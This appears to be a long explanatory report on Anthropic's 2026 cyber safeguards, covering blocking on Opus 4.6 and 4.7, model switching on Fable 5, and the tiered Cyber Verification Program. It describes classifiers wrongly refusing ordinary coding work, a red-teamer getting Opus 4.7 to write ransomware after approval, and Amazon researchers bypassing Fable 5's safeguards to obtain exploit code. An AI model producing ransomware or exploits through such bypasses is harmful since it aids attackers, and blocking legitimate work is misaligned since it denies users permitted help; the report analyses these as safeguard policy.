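Saikat Chakrabarti, a candidate for Congress, asked why Anthropic had released the model when one outside tester, Apollo Research, had been unable to reach a formal assessment. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had studied this model from more angles than any earlier one and had used two other outside testing organisations. His answer concerned the model's own tendency to misbehave and did not address the criticism about cyber thresholds.

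Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, gave Chakrabarti a commercial explanation, saying that competition was fierce and that companies faced no meaningful minimum safety requirement beyond publishing a policy. In remarks that Mowshowitz also quoted, Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, made the related point that a developer that adopts costly safeguards alone has reason to expect a less cautious competitor to benefit. Blocking could cost Anthropic business in this way, because a security tester whose work it stopped could take the job to another company's model.

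## Blocking begins in April 2026

In early April 2026, people who used Opus 4.6 for security work complained that Anthropic had started to block it. In February, the company had said only that it "may" do so. On 7 April, Anthropic gave a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. On 16 April, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, with automatic blocking and a scheme for security professionals to apply for exemptions.

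### The first blocks on Opus 4.6

PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, collected complaints from around 5 and 6 April that Claude Code had stopped doing exploit development and vulnerability analysis tasks that had worked a few days earlier. Tim Becker, one of the people affected, tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and each time got the same error, that the request had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content".

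If anything earlier in the conversation counted as a violation, even a simple follow-up message could be blocked, and the researcher had to start a new session. One person called this "absolutely obnoxious". It probably happened because a language model processes the whole conversation each time it answers, including the files it has opened. A safeguard that checks the same text will encounter the offending passage again with every message. For example, if the tester of the photo viewer asked for an exploit in the morning and a patch in the same session that afternoon, the exploit could cause a block on the patch.

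Files could cause the same problem even when the user hadn't asked for an exploit. At least one user found that Claude Code's agents failed when they read security-related content in a codebase. A developer called Theo reported that Claude Code gave an error when asked to analyse its own source code.

The only official remedy was the Cyber Use Case form, and PiunikaWeb could not find out how long approval took. On its help page, Anthropic acknowledged that it was rolling out new protections that might flag legitimate defensive work, much as it had warned in February.

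Anthropic's April announcements do not give a date for the first blocks on Opus 4.6. The earliest account, gentic.news' *Claude Code's New Cybersecurity Guardrails* (2026), reported on 28 March that users had encountered blocks since late February. The article was machine-generated from forum posts, so it is weak evidence for the February date. But it quotes the same error message that Becker saw a week later, so some users were probably already being blocked by late March. Anthropic may have extended the blocks gradually, so that many researchers first noticed them in April.

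These blocks are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that it first tested its new cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 may have had an earlier or milder version. It did have some kind of cyber block by May, when a user of the code editor Cursor posted an error log from Opus 4.6 under the title *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*. The log contained the label "cyber_policy_review".

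None of these reports links the blocks to the six probes announced in February. The Mythos Preview system card comes closest. It describes probes for three categories of activity and Anthropic's plan to block two of those categories on strong models for general release. The blocks on Opus 4.7 cover two categories with the same names, so probes very probably played a part there. It is a reasonable guess that they also played a part in the earlier blocks on Opus 4.6.

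Becker argued that the blocks affect the wrong people. He wrote that real attackers run models on their own machines and that no sophisticated attacker would waste a zero-day by sending it to Anthropic. The point about zero-days is plausible, because an attacker has good reason to keep a secret flaw out of another company's logs. But the general claim that real attackers run their own models is wrong, because the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 had run its campaign through Claude Code.

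### Restricting access to Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to secure their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

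The reason was the model's skill at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the Firefox experiment, in which Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. In another test, the researchers ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from an ordinary crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program at tier 5. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

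Developing an exploit with Mythos Preview took little expertise. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it in the evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. Mythos Preview did not share the weakness at writing exploits that had made Opus 4.6 less dangerous.

Project Glasswing restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview, whereas blocking restricts what people may do with a model they already have. Choosing customers in advance can exclude a thief whose requests would be identical to a developer's. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explained that only organisations on an initial list could use the model on Amazon's cloud, and that AWS staff would contact them directly.

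Under this method, a hospital's security team that was not on the list could not use Mythos Preview even for harmless work, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme. The method also offered little protection against a dishonest employee or a stolen login at an approved organisation. That may be one reason Anthropic kept its probes running on the partners' traffic, though the probes did not block anything.

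Carlini and colleagues expected models with similar abilities to become widely available, and wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before then. They had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone that day, attackers could have used it to find many of the same flaws before they were fixed. The researchers expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as defenders had from fuzzers, but they thought attackers might have the advantage for a while if AI companies released such models carelessly.

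Anthropic wanted its users to eventually be able to deploy models of this strength safely and at scale. This required safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and Anthropic planned to try them first on "an upcoming Claude Opus model" that posed less risk. In a footnote, it promised a Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose work the safeguards affected.

### Automatic blocking on Opus 4.7

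The upcoming model was Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the model had safeguards that "automatically detect and block" requests indicating prohibited or high-risk cyber uses.

During training, Anthropic had also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber abilities, which means weakening them while leaving other skills intact. It did not say in the post how well this had worked. Juan Carlos Munera, in *Claude Opus 4.7 Drops with Built-In Cyber Safeguards*, noted that Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview, and called the gap intentional. Anthropic had not said that it was. Mythos Preview was the stronger model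 in general, so it would probably have scored higher even if Anthropic had not tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber abilities.

The blocks did not cover every Claude model. When a block stopped a request, the error message suggested switching to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. An attacker could also switch, but would then be using a model that is much weaker at hacking.

Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 was a trial, and that what it learned from using the safeguards on real customers would help it work towards "a broad release of Mythos-class models". Munera observed that security professionals were helping to calibrate the safeguards whether they realised it or not, since each wrongly blocked request gave Anthropic information.

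Such a trial is much better at revealing legitimate work blocked by mistake than attacks that get through. Testers who are wrongly blocked will often complain or fill in a form, but Anthropic learns that an attacker got past the safeguards only if its other monitoring or a victim's investigation uncovers it. The most capable attackers also had less reason to attack the safeguards on Opus 4.7 than they would have on a model that could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview. Finding few successful attacks on Opus 4.7 would therefore have been weak evidence that the same safeguards could protect a stronger model.

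### The rules of the first verification programme

The Cyber Verification Program initially had a single level of access, which Anthropic replaced with three tiers in October. At launch, Munera complained that the company had not said publicly what its criteria for approval were, what approval would unlock, or whether approval would carry over to later models. Anthropic explained the rules more fully on its help page, which by July divided the blocks as follows.

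| Category | Anthropic's examples | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Mass theft of data, writing ransomware | Blocked | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Exploiting vulnerabilities, building attack tools | Blocked | Open for legitimate defensive work |

An approved tester could therefore ask for an exploit to confirm the flaw in the photo viewer, but not for ransomware, even to show a client what an intruder might do next.

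Anthropic justified the first category by saying that such activities are "almost always used maliciously", which is true of ransomware but less true of some other prohibited activities. In its July post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that defenders regularly practise evading security software and copying data out of a network. It said it prohibited both activities because they could do so much harm and were common in real attacks.

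It was less clear whether people who only look for vulnerabilities needed to join the programme. Finding flaws was in neither blocked category, yet in the launch post Anthropic listed "vulnerability research" first among the kinds of work for which professionals should join. Anthropic may have included it because such research often involves writing an exploit to prove that a flaw matters.

Applying was free, and by July Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. Approval applied only to one organisation's account number, so a tester approved through an employer would still face the blocks when using a personal account.

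To join the programme, customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data. Organisations with a zero data retention arrangement could not use the ordinary application form in April, but by July those on the API could set up a separate workspace in which Anthropic retained their conversations. The requirement makes sense because, once Anthropic has lifted a block, reviewing conversations is one of the few ways left to catch an approved user who misuses the model. But a security firm's conversations may describe a client's unpatched flaws, which the firm may have promised to keep confidential.

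Anthropic sold Opus 4.7 through the three largest cloud companies, but in July customers could apply on only one of those companies' platforms.

| Where the customer uses Claude | How to apply in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's website, Claude Code or API | Through an online portal, by an administrator |
| Microsoft Foundry | Through the Cyber Use Case form |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not available |
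| Google Vertex AI | Not available |
| Other companies' products | Only if the company takes part |

Anthropic announced no exemption from the blocks for Bedrock or Vertex, so penetration testers on those platforms apparently faced the blocks with no way to have them lifted. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave the reason for Amazon's Bedrock, which did not yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme required by default. This also answers, for Bedrock, the question Anthropic had left open in February of who would read the flags when a customer used Claude through another company's cloud.

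People who used Claude inside other companies' products could be left with nowhere to apply. A developer of security software complained on Cursor's forum, in a post titled *Cyber blocks*, that Opus 4.8, the next model, had become almost unusable. Anthropic's form told the developer to apply through Cursor, which had no application process. A Cursor employee replied that the company was working on one and would offer it to large business customers first.

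Another gap may be that the single-level scheme did not cover Opus 4.6. The latest version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that the scheme covered Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It does not mention Opus 4.6, even though its users had been the first to need an exemption.

### A red-teamer's experience

*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the programme's first weeks. Helton does red teaming, which means attacking an organisation with its permission to test its defences. The safeguards blocked Helton's request for Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new options for git hooks, which are small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. An attacker can hide malicious commands in them, but programmers use them every day.

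Helton applied for and received approval for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days later. According to the confirmation, ransomware would still be off limits. Helton then asked Claude Code for ransomware, and Opus 4.7 wrote it.

If that result is typical, the programme's main rule did not hold, because approval removed a block that Anthropic said would stay in place for everyone. One demonstration cannot show how often this happened, and Helton did not report how well the ransomware would have worked on a real victim's computer. But this was a clear case, because Anthropic itself had given ransomware as an example of something it would always block. Helton also thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust", which matters more if approval unlocks more than Anthropic intended.

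Helton compared the scheme with the "know your customer" rules that require American banks to verify their clients' identities, learn their normal activity, and examine risky clients more closely. Banks that ignored signs of crime could not escape liability by pleading ignorance. Helton wondered whether Anthropic was preparing a similar defence in case a victim sued over an attack using Claude, and whether weak checks would help in court.

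The comparison fits the identity check fairly well but the blocks less well. A bank looks for departures from a client's usual behaviour, while Anthropic blocked unapproved users according to the category of their request, so a professional who had written exploits with Claude every day for months would still be stopped.

### The complaints of April and May

The Register, a technology news site, counted complaints about refusals in Claude Code's public bug tracker. It found only a handful in a typical month of 2025. According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarised The Register's article, the number had climbed since October and passed 30 in April 2026.

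The individual reports show the kinds of mistakes people encountered. Claude refused material from a cybersecurity course and blocked some API customers even though Anthropic had granted them an exemption. Users also reported refusals of requests that had little to do with hacking, including prompts in Russian and work on the structure of biological molecules. The Register counted refusals under the whole Usage Policy, so its total is not limited to cyber blocks.

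The 30 complaints are also not enough to calculate an error rate. Most people who encounter an error never report it. The complaints would represent 300 wrongly blocked users if one in ten complained, but 30,000 if one in a thousand did. Even if the true number were known, calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people had used Claude Code for similar work without trouble.

The rise is a little more informative than the total, but several things could have contributed to it. Claude Code may have had more users. Once the blocks were in the news, people who might have ignored an error had a reason to report it. Many users were already annoyed, and Axios reported weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse. Anthropic reviewed those complaints and found three unrelated faults, including a decision on 4 March to make Claude Code reason less by default. It reversed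 that decision on 7 April and had fixed all three faults by 20 April. The faults would not have caused Usage Policy errors, but they may have made users quicker to complain about them. A monthly total also combines two weeks of Opus 4.6 with two weeks of Opus 4.7, so it cannot show how much the new model added.

Cursor offers better evidence that Opus 4.7 made things worse, because it passes its customers' requests to Claude and sees the resulting errors. After a user complained in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a Cursor staff member replied that the new model had "noticeably stricter filters than 4.6" and that the company was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". Cursor gave no figures and had an interest in blaming Anthropic for its customers' problems, but unlike a single user, it could compare the two models across many customers.

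Some of the blocked requests were very simple. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), another Cursor user listed changing a setting from true to false and writing "Hello, world!", a traditional first programming exercise. The blocks became more frequent even when the user repeated the same prompt. In May, Cursor's staff said in *Request blocked by Anthropic* that the likely reason was that the filter checked the whole conversation and codebase, so a harmless message could be blocked because of what surrounded it. Staff had earlier named files that handle logins, encryption and network traffic as possible triggers. Almost every commercial website has such files, which would explain why a safeguard meant to stop hackers also blocked ordinary programmers, especially in long sessions, where false alarms accumulate.

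Some of the refusals may have been software faults. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Mowshowitz noted "outright bugs" in the release of Opus 4.7 and strange refusals "in places they don't belong", and said Anthropic had not solved all of these problems.

### Anthropic's answer on false positives and appeals

By July, Anthropic had acknowledged on its help page that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and that approved users "may still experience blocks on legitimate work". It said it was trying to reduce both kinds of error but gave no rate for either, so customers could not tell whether it was succeeding.

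According to the page, users who thought a block was wrong should first check that they were signed in to the approved organisation and that their work was not in the prohibited category. They could then submit a report or an appeal. The procedure was much the same in September, when Anthropic (2026) told a customer by email that its team would review the specific block and use the feedback to refine the safeguards. Such a review might restore access the next day or the next week, too late for the session that the block had interrupted. The delay matters to penetration testers, who usually have a fixed number of days to finish a job.

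A block is a lighter penalty than an account ban, which Anthropic handled through a separate procedure. On its page about warnings and appeals, Anthropic told banned users to log in and complete a form, after which the Safeguards team could investigate. It told users warned by mistake to send an email. Warnings to API customers depended on how much violating behaviour Anthropic detected across the whole account. The company did not explain whether blocked requests counted towards that total. If they did, a tester who kept rewording a legitimate request until it got through could also receive a warning.

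## Narrower blocks and wider verification, June to December 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with its strictest cyber blocks yet, then loosened them over the following months. By December anyone could use its newest Opus model to search source code for vulnerabilities, but people still needed approval to write exploits or search compiled programs. Anthropic had also split its single level of approval into three, and the US government helped review applicants for the highest.

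### Fable 5 and the switch to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, went only to selected Glasswing partners. About a week earlier, while adding partners to Project Glasswing, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other AI company had developed safeguards robust enough for a wide release. Anthropic said the safeguards had to be both strong and precise, which it called "a major challenge", but Fable 5's safeguards turned out to be strong and imprecise.

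As SC Media reported, they consisted of a probe followed by a classifier, like those in Anthropic's January paper. If the classifier confirmed the probe's flag, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice about the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stayed with Opus 4.8 until the user changed it back. Changing back could cause another switch, because the flagged request was still in the conversation.

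This was gentler than the April blocks because a programmer flagged by mistake usually still got an answer. It also suited Anthropic's aim of withholding Mythos-level abilities rather than all help with security. But Opus 4.8 had its own blocks, so a tester who asked for an exploit could be blocked twice. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explained that developers who used Fable 5 through the API got an outright refusal unless they had set up the switch themselves.

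Security researchers objected almost immediately. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security group said the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo told TechCrunch that a request to "write secure code" caused a switch. According to The Context (2026), another researcher complained that "even asking for a code review" had the same effect. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* described the same problem among people who audit smart contracts, the programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency.

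Suiche suspected that the safeguards reacted to keywords. it-daily's *False Positives* gave this some support, reporting that words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a prompt or project file could trigger a switch or a block. Programmers working in C, C++ and Rust, who use such words routinely, seemed to be affected most. Anthropic's safeguards did more than match words, but a probe trained on attacks can learn to react to the whole subject of security, which users would find hard to distinguish from keyword matching. The probes that Google DeepMind tested in January had erred in the same direction.

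Varin Khera of SECStrike.ai told SecurityWeek that Anthropic had reported a false positive rate of roughly 5 per cent, but that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards far more often in SECStrike.ai's own tests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* correctly described the 5 per cent figure as the share of sessions in which a switch happened, justified or not. The figure also covered all customers, most of whom are not security professionals.

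In a statement about access to the new models, Anthropic boasted that its safeguards were so strong that "many users have complained that they are overly broad". This is a poor argument, because a safeguard can stop a code review and still miss an attack that someone has divided into small steps.

### A stricter classifier after the June suspension

Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

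The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code, including Opus 4.6 and the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had revealed no ability unique to Mythos.

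Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, even though, by its own account, the problem it fixed had exposed nothing dangerous. The company worked on the fix with the government while its best public model was offline, so the wish to restore the model probably motivated the fix at least as much as the technical risk did.

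### Which vulnerabilities anyone may look for

In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The April scheme had treated finding vulnerabilities as a single activity in the least restricted category, but Anthropic now divided it in two.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Malware, ransomware, evading security software | Block |
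| High-risk dual use | Exploits, penetration testing, "high-uplift" vulnerability finding | Block until Anthropic can identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing malware | Allow; any blocks are probably mistakes |

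"High-uplift" finding means finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would not easily find. Anthropic generally believed that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about a flaw, and it cited the US government's long-standing position that responsibly disclosing new flaws usually serves the national interest. It made two exceptions. Claude should not generate exploits automatically, because attackers can turn a public report or a patch into an exploit. Fable 5 also should not find the very complex flaws that normally only top experts can identify.

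The standard for the second exception depends on what everyone else can do. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks works the same way. Anthropic illustrated the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Getting a model to find the flaw at that time would have been a serious breach, but doing so now would not count at all because every scanner detects it.

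Comparing Fable 5 with the alternatives is a sensible way to estimate harm, but it is hard to use as a rule for a classifier, because when a user submits code and asks for flaws, nobody yet knows whether it contains one that only Fable 5 could find. The rule also withholds the most useful findings from defenders without approval, since the flaws that no other tool can find are the ones they are most likely to have missed.

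### Opus 5 and the line between source code and binaries

Opus 5, also released in July, had a simpler rule. According to its system card, its safeguards matched Fable 5's except that they permitted "source-code vulnerability discovery at all access levels". They still blocked searching compiled binaries for vulnerabilities.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. The photo viewer's developer has both, but a customer or a thief normally gets only the binary. Someone who asks Claude to search a binary is therefore more likely to be examining someone else's product. Anthropic justified the distinction along these lines, saying that source-code search supports defenders and that binary search is more typical of attackers.

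SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at close to the rate of Mythos 5 but was much worse at developing exploits. Anthropic said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, and it expected about 85 per cent fewer interventions than on Fable 5. Requests for exploits, penetration testing or a search of a binary could still trigger a switch to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic introduced its probes in February largely because Opus 4.6 was so good at finding flaws in source code. Five months later, it let every customer do the same work with Opus 5, a much better model. This also weakened the July rule for Fable 5. Anthropic's definition of high-uplift excluded flaws that a widely available model could find, so once Opus 5 was on general sale, the flaws it could readily find no longer counted.

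The change is easier to justify if exploits are the real danger. If defenders can search freely for vulnerabilities and attackers cannot get working exploits, defenders should benefit more than attackers. The change also lets maintainers check a code base without first explaining who they are. Most of the complaints in April and June were about having to give that explanation.

However, whether a request involves source code or a binary is weak evidence of whether the user is an attacker or a defender. All of the 500 flaws announced in February were in open-source software, which attackers can also download. In October, Anthropic described the permitted activity as finding vulnerabilities "in your own source code", but Claude usually cannot check who owns the code. An attacker could find a flaw with Opus 5 and then write the exploit by hand or with another company's model. The rule also hinders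 some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to examine the closed software in a medical device but has only the binary.

### What the 60 per cent figure for Fable 5.1 measures

In September, Anthropic reported about 60 per cent fewer safeguard interventions per Claude Code session for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5. A fall of that size would reduce 10 interventions in every 100 sessions to about four.

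Interventions fall when a classifier makes fewer mistakes, but also when it misses more misuse or when the company decides to permit more, so the figure is not a measure of errors. Anthropic had made Fable 5's safeguards stricter for ordinary programmers in July, so a fall of 60 per cent from the July level would be a smaller improvement on the version that people complained about in June.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber safeguards remained among the least precise. When a safeguard stopped a request before Claude had written anything, Anthropic charged the customer if the reason was biology, AI development or an attempt to copy the model, but not if it was cyber. Anthropic said the three charged categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September.

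Two other statements show that security professionals could still expect to be blocked often. On its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic told users with routine cybersecurity tasks to expect "high fallback rates". Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, published on 6 October 2026, said that the company's generally available models had conservative safeguards "that block most cyber work". That is hard to reconcile with a list of permitted tasks that included code review, threat modelling and finding vulnerabilities, unless "cyber work" means specialists' work and excludes what programmers do to secure their own code.

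For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic was also trying to treat users differently without asking them to apply. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company was refining its safeguards by considering "a range of account trust signals". It does not name the signals, so a customer cannot tell how to earn that trust.

### The three tiers

On 6 October, Anthropic merged the Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing into one programme with three tiers. Each tier included Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models. The table shows the rules in early December, according to Anthropic.

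| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, ranking and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
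| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its list omits evading security software and copying stolen data out of a network, which Anthropic had prohibited on Fable 5 in July. The middle tier covers "adversary emulation", or imitating real attackers, so Anthropic probably now lets approved teams do some of this work. Anthropic does not say so explicitly, and the list may be incomplete.

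Anthropic tested the boundaries between the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage offensive operations. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that the company made 50 attempts with Opus 5.5 at each level of access.

| Access | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt |
| Defense | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 |

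With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. This is good evidence that the safeguards do not hinder approved testers in this middle tier, at least on this benchmark. The test is weaker evidence that the lower levels stop attackers, because its tasks were openly offensive, whereas the attackers of 2025 disguised theirs. The test also does not show how often Defense Access blocks the legitimate work it is meant to allow.

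### What applicants have to prove

A business that applies for Defense Access verifies its identity and describes its security work. Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence. An established testing firm can offer one of several credentials in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of a recognised association of incident responders, or a recent CVE credit, which names the firm in a public record as the finder of a vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

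A company's own red team has to show that its employer runs a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. No other rule comes as close to establishing whether a test is authorised, which neither a probe nor the model can determine from a conversation. But the team gives this confirmation only once, when it applies, and Anthropic does not check permission for each test.

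Specialized Access is for testing systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and the networks through which banks pay each other. Even applicants who run such a system must show that they have authority to attack it and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every new applicant in depth "in collaboration with the US government". Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which reprinted a Reuters report, also says that the two vet each member together. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without needing new approval for current models.

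Neither account makes clear whether the government can veto an applicant. It had that power in practice in June, when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations only after the government approved it. A foreign power company may reasonably hesitate to disclose its weak points in a process that involves another country's government, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more organisations from outside the United States.

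### Security controls and the 15 December deadline

Once Anthropic lifts the blocks for an account, anyone who steals the login can also use Claude without them. The programme therefore sets rules for how members sign in.

Defense Access initially required multi-factor authentication, which means proving identity with something besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. From 15 December 2026 it requires a type of multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. A criminal can steal a code by getting the victim to type it into a fake login page, but a physical security key works only with the real website.

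Also from 15 December, Anthropic no longer accepts API keys for Defense Access. These keys are long passwords that let a customer's software use Claude, and a stolen one works until someone cancels it or it expires. Anthropic had earlier limited them to seven days. It recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through the system it runs on and receives a temporary credential.

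The two higher tiers require phishing-resistant sign-in from the start, along with company email accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic's instructions on API keys are inconsistent. An organisation applying for either tier has to attest that it replaces its keys at least every seven days, but it has to turn them off altogether to activate the access.

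These rules are demanding but proportionate for a testing firm, which holds its clients' secrets anyway.

### One bug hunter's application

Suppose the company that makes the photo viewer runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws under published rules. An independent bug hunter wants to take part.

If the viewer is open source, the hunter can search its code with Opus 5.5 without applying to anyone. If the company distributes only the binary, the same search may trigger a switch to Opus 4.8. Asking for an exploit to prove a flaw may also trigger the switch, and Opus 4.8 may then block the request.

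Anthropic accepts individuals into the programme only for Defense Access, on any paid plan. To apply, the hunter shows a passport or other official photo identification, describes the work and accepts the terms, and may also have to take a live selfie. Reuters reported in October that researchers needed a record of reported vulnerabilities, and Todd described the same condition in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Anthropic's December instructions for individuals do not list it, though a good record would presumably help. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and a rejected hunter can reapply after seven days.

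Approval covers bug bounty work that the hunter does independently and within the bounty's rules. The hunter can now ask Claude to confirm that the caption flaw is real and judge how serious it is. But exploit development and penetration testing require Red Team Access, which is not open to individuals. The line between confirming a flaw and developing an exploit is unclear, because the most convincing confirmation is often an exploit. If the bounty also covers the company's website, trying to break into it would fall outside the hunter's tier, even though the company invited it.

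The old programme allowed more here. In an approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic lifted the default blocks on "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" together. Anthropic let existing members keep that access on the models they already used, so someone who joined in September may be able to do more on an older Opus model than someone who joined in November can on a new one.

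The hunter could register a company and apply for Red Team Access. The route for small firms requires two certified testers, which rules out a person working alone. The company could qualify through the other route with a recent CVE credit in its name, but not every fixed flaw gets a CVE number. The hunter would also need an Enterprise or API account and all of the tier's security controls, including a background check, even if the hunter is the company's only employee. Meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval.

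If a client sees the hunter's reports and offers a paid contract, approval for internal work does not cover that contract. The hunter would have to register the service separately and name a company officer to sign off on it. Serving clients without that approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

### Gains for vetted defenders and costs for newcomers

The October programme is a large improvement for professional red teams. It offers models that Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing partners, and in the company's test the safeguards no longer blocked the work. Regional hospitals and volunteers who maintain open-source software can also get at least the lowest tier. That is probably the more important gain, since few of them would have been invited to join Glasswing.

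How much this improves security depends on how many vulnerabilities are patched. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but Todd noted that fewer than half of the partners in the survey disclosed how many they had patched. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new programme for defenders on 8 October, it wrote that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

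Members of Defense Access give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described them as accepting closer surveillance in return for models without their filters, although the programme keeps many of the filters. It still requires data retention by default. Anthropic already keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. According to The Hacker News, it promised to use the data only for safety and to log every time a person reads it. But Opus 5 can be used with zero data retention outside the programme, so a firm that uses that model can lose this protection by joining.

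Some organisations are exempt and can join without retention. Anthropic also plans a service that will let eligible members keep the data in cloud storage they control. Todd expected it in the autumn, but it was not yet generally available in early December.

Organisations can also fail for reasons unrelated to their skill or honesty. In October, Anthropic listed the legal environment an organisation operates in, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but an honest testing firm can do little about them if they come from the country where it operates.

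People new to security testing have no certificate, client or published finding, and the safeguards block some of the work they would do to earn these. The identity check, which OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also used, is a small obstacle for most people but a serious one for researchers who publish under a pseudonym.

Anthropic has tried to spread some of the benefits without opening the models further. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argued that the greatest risk arises when a user can instruct a model directly, and that a user who receives only a finished patch or alert can do far less harm. Anthropic therefore let Enterprise customers run scans with Mythos 5 on code they own. In October it added free scans for open-source projects that sign up. These scans help the people responsible for software, but not bug hunters,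 who usually look at software that belongs to somebody else.

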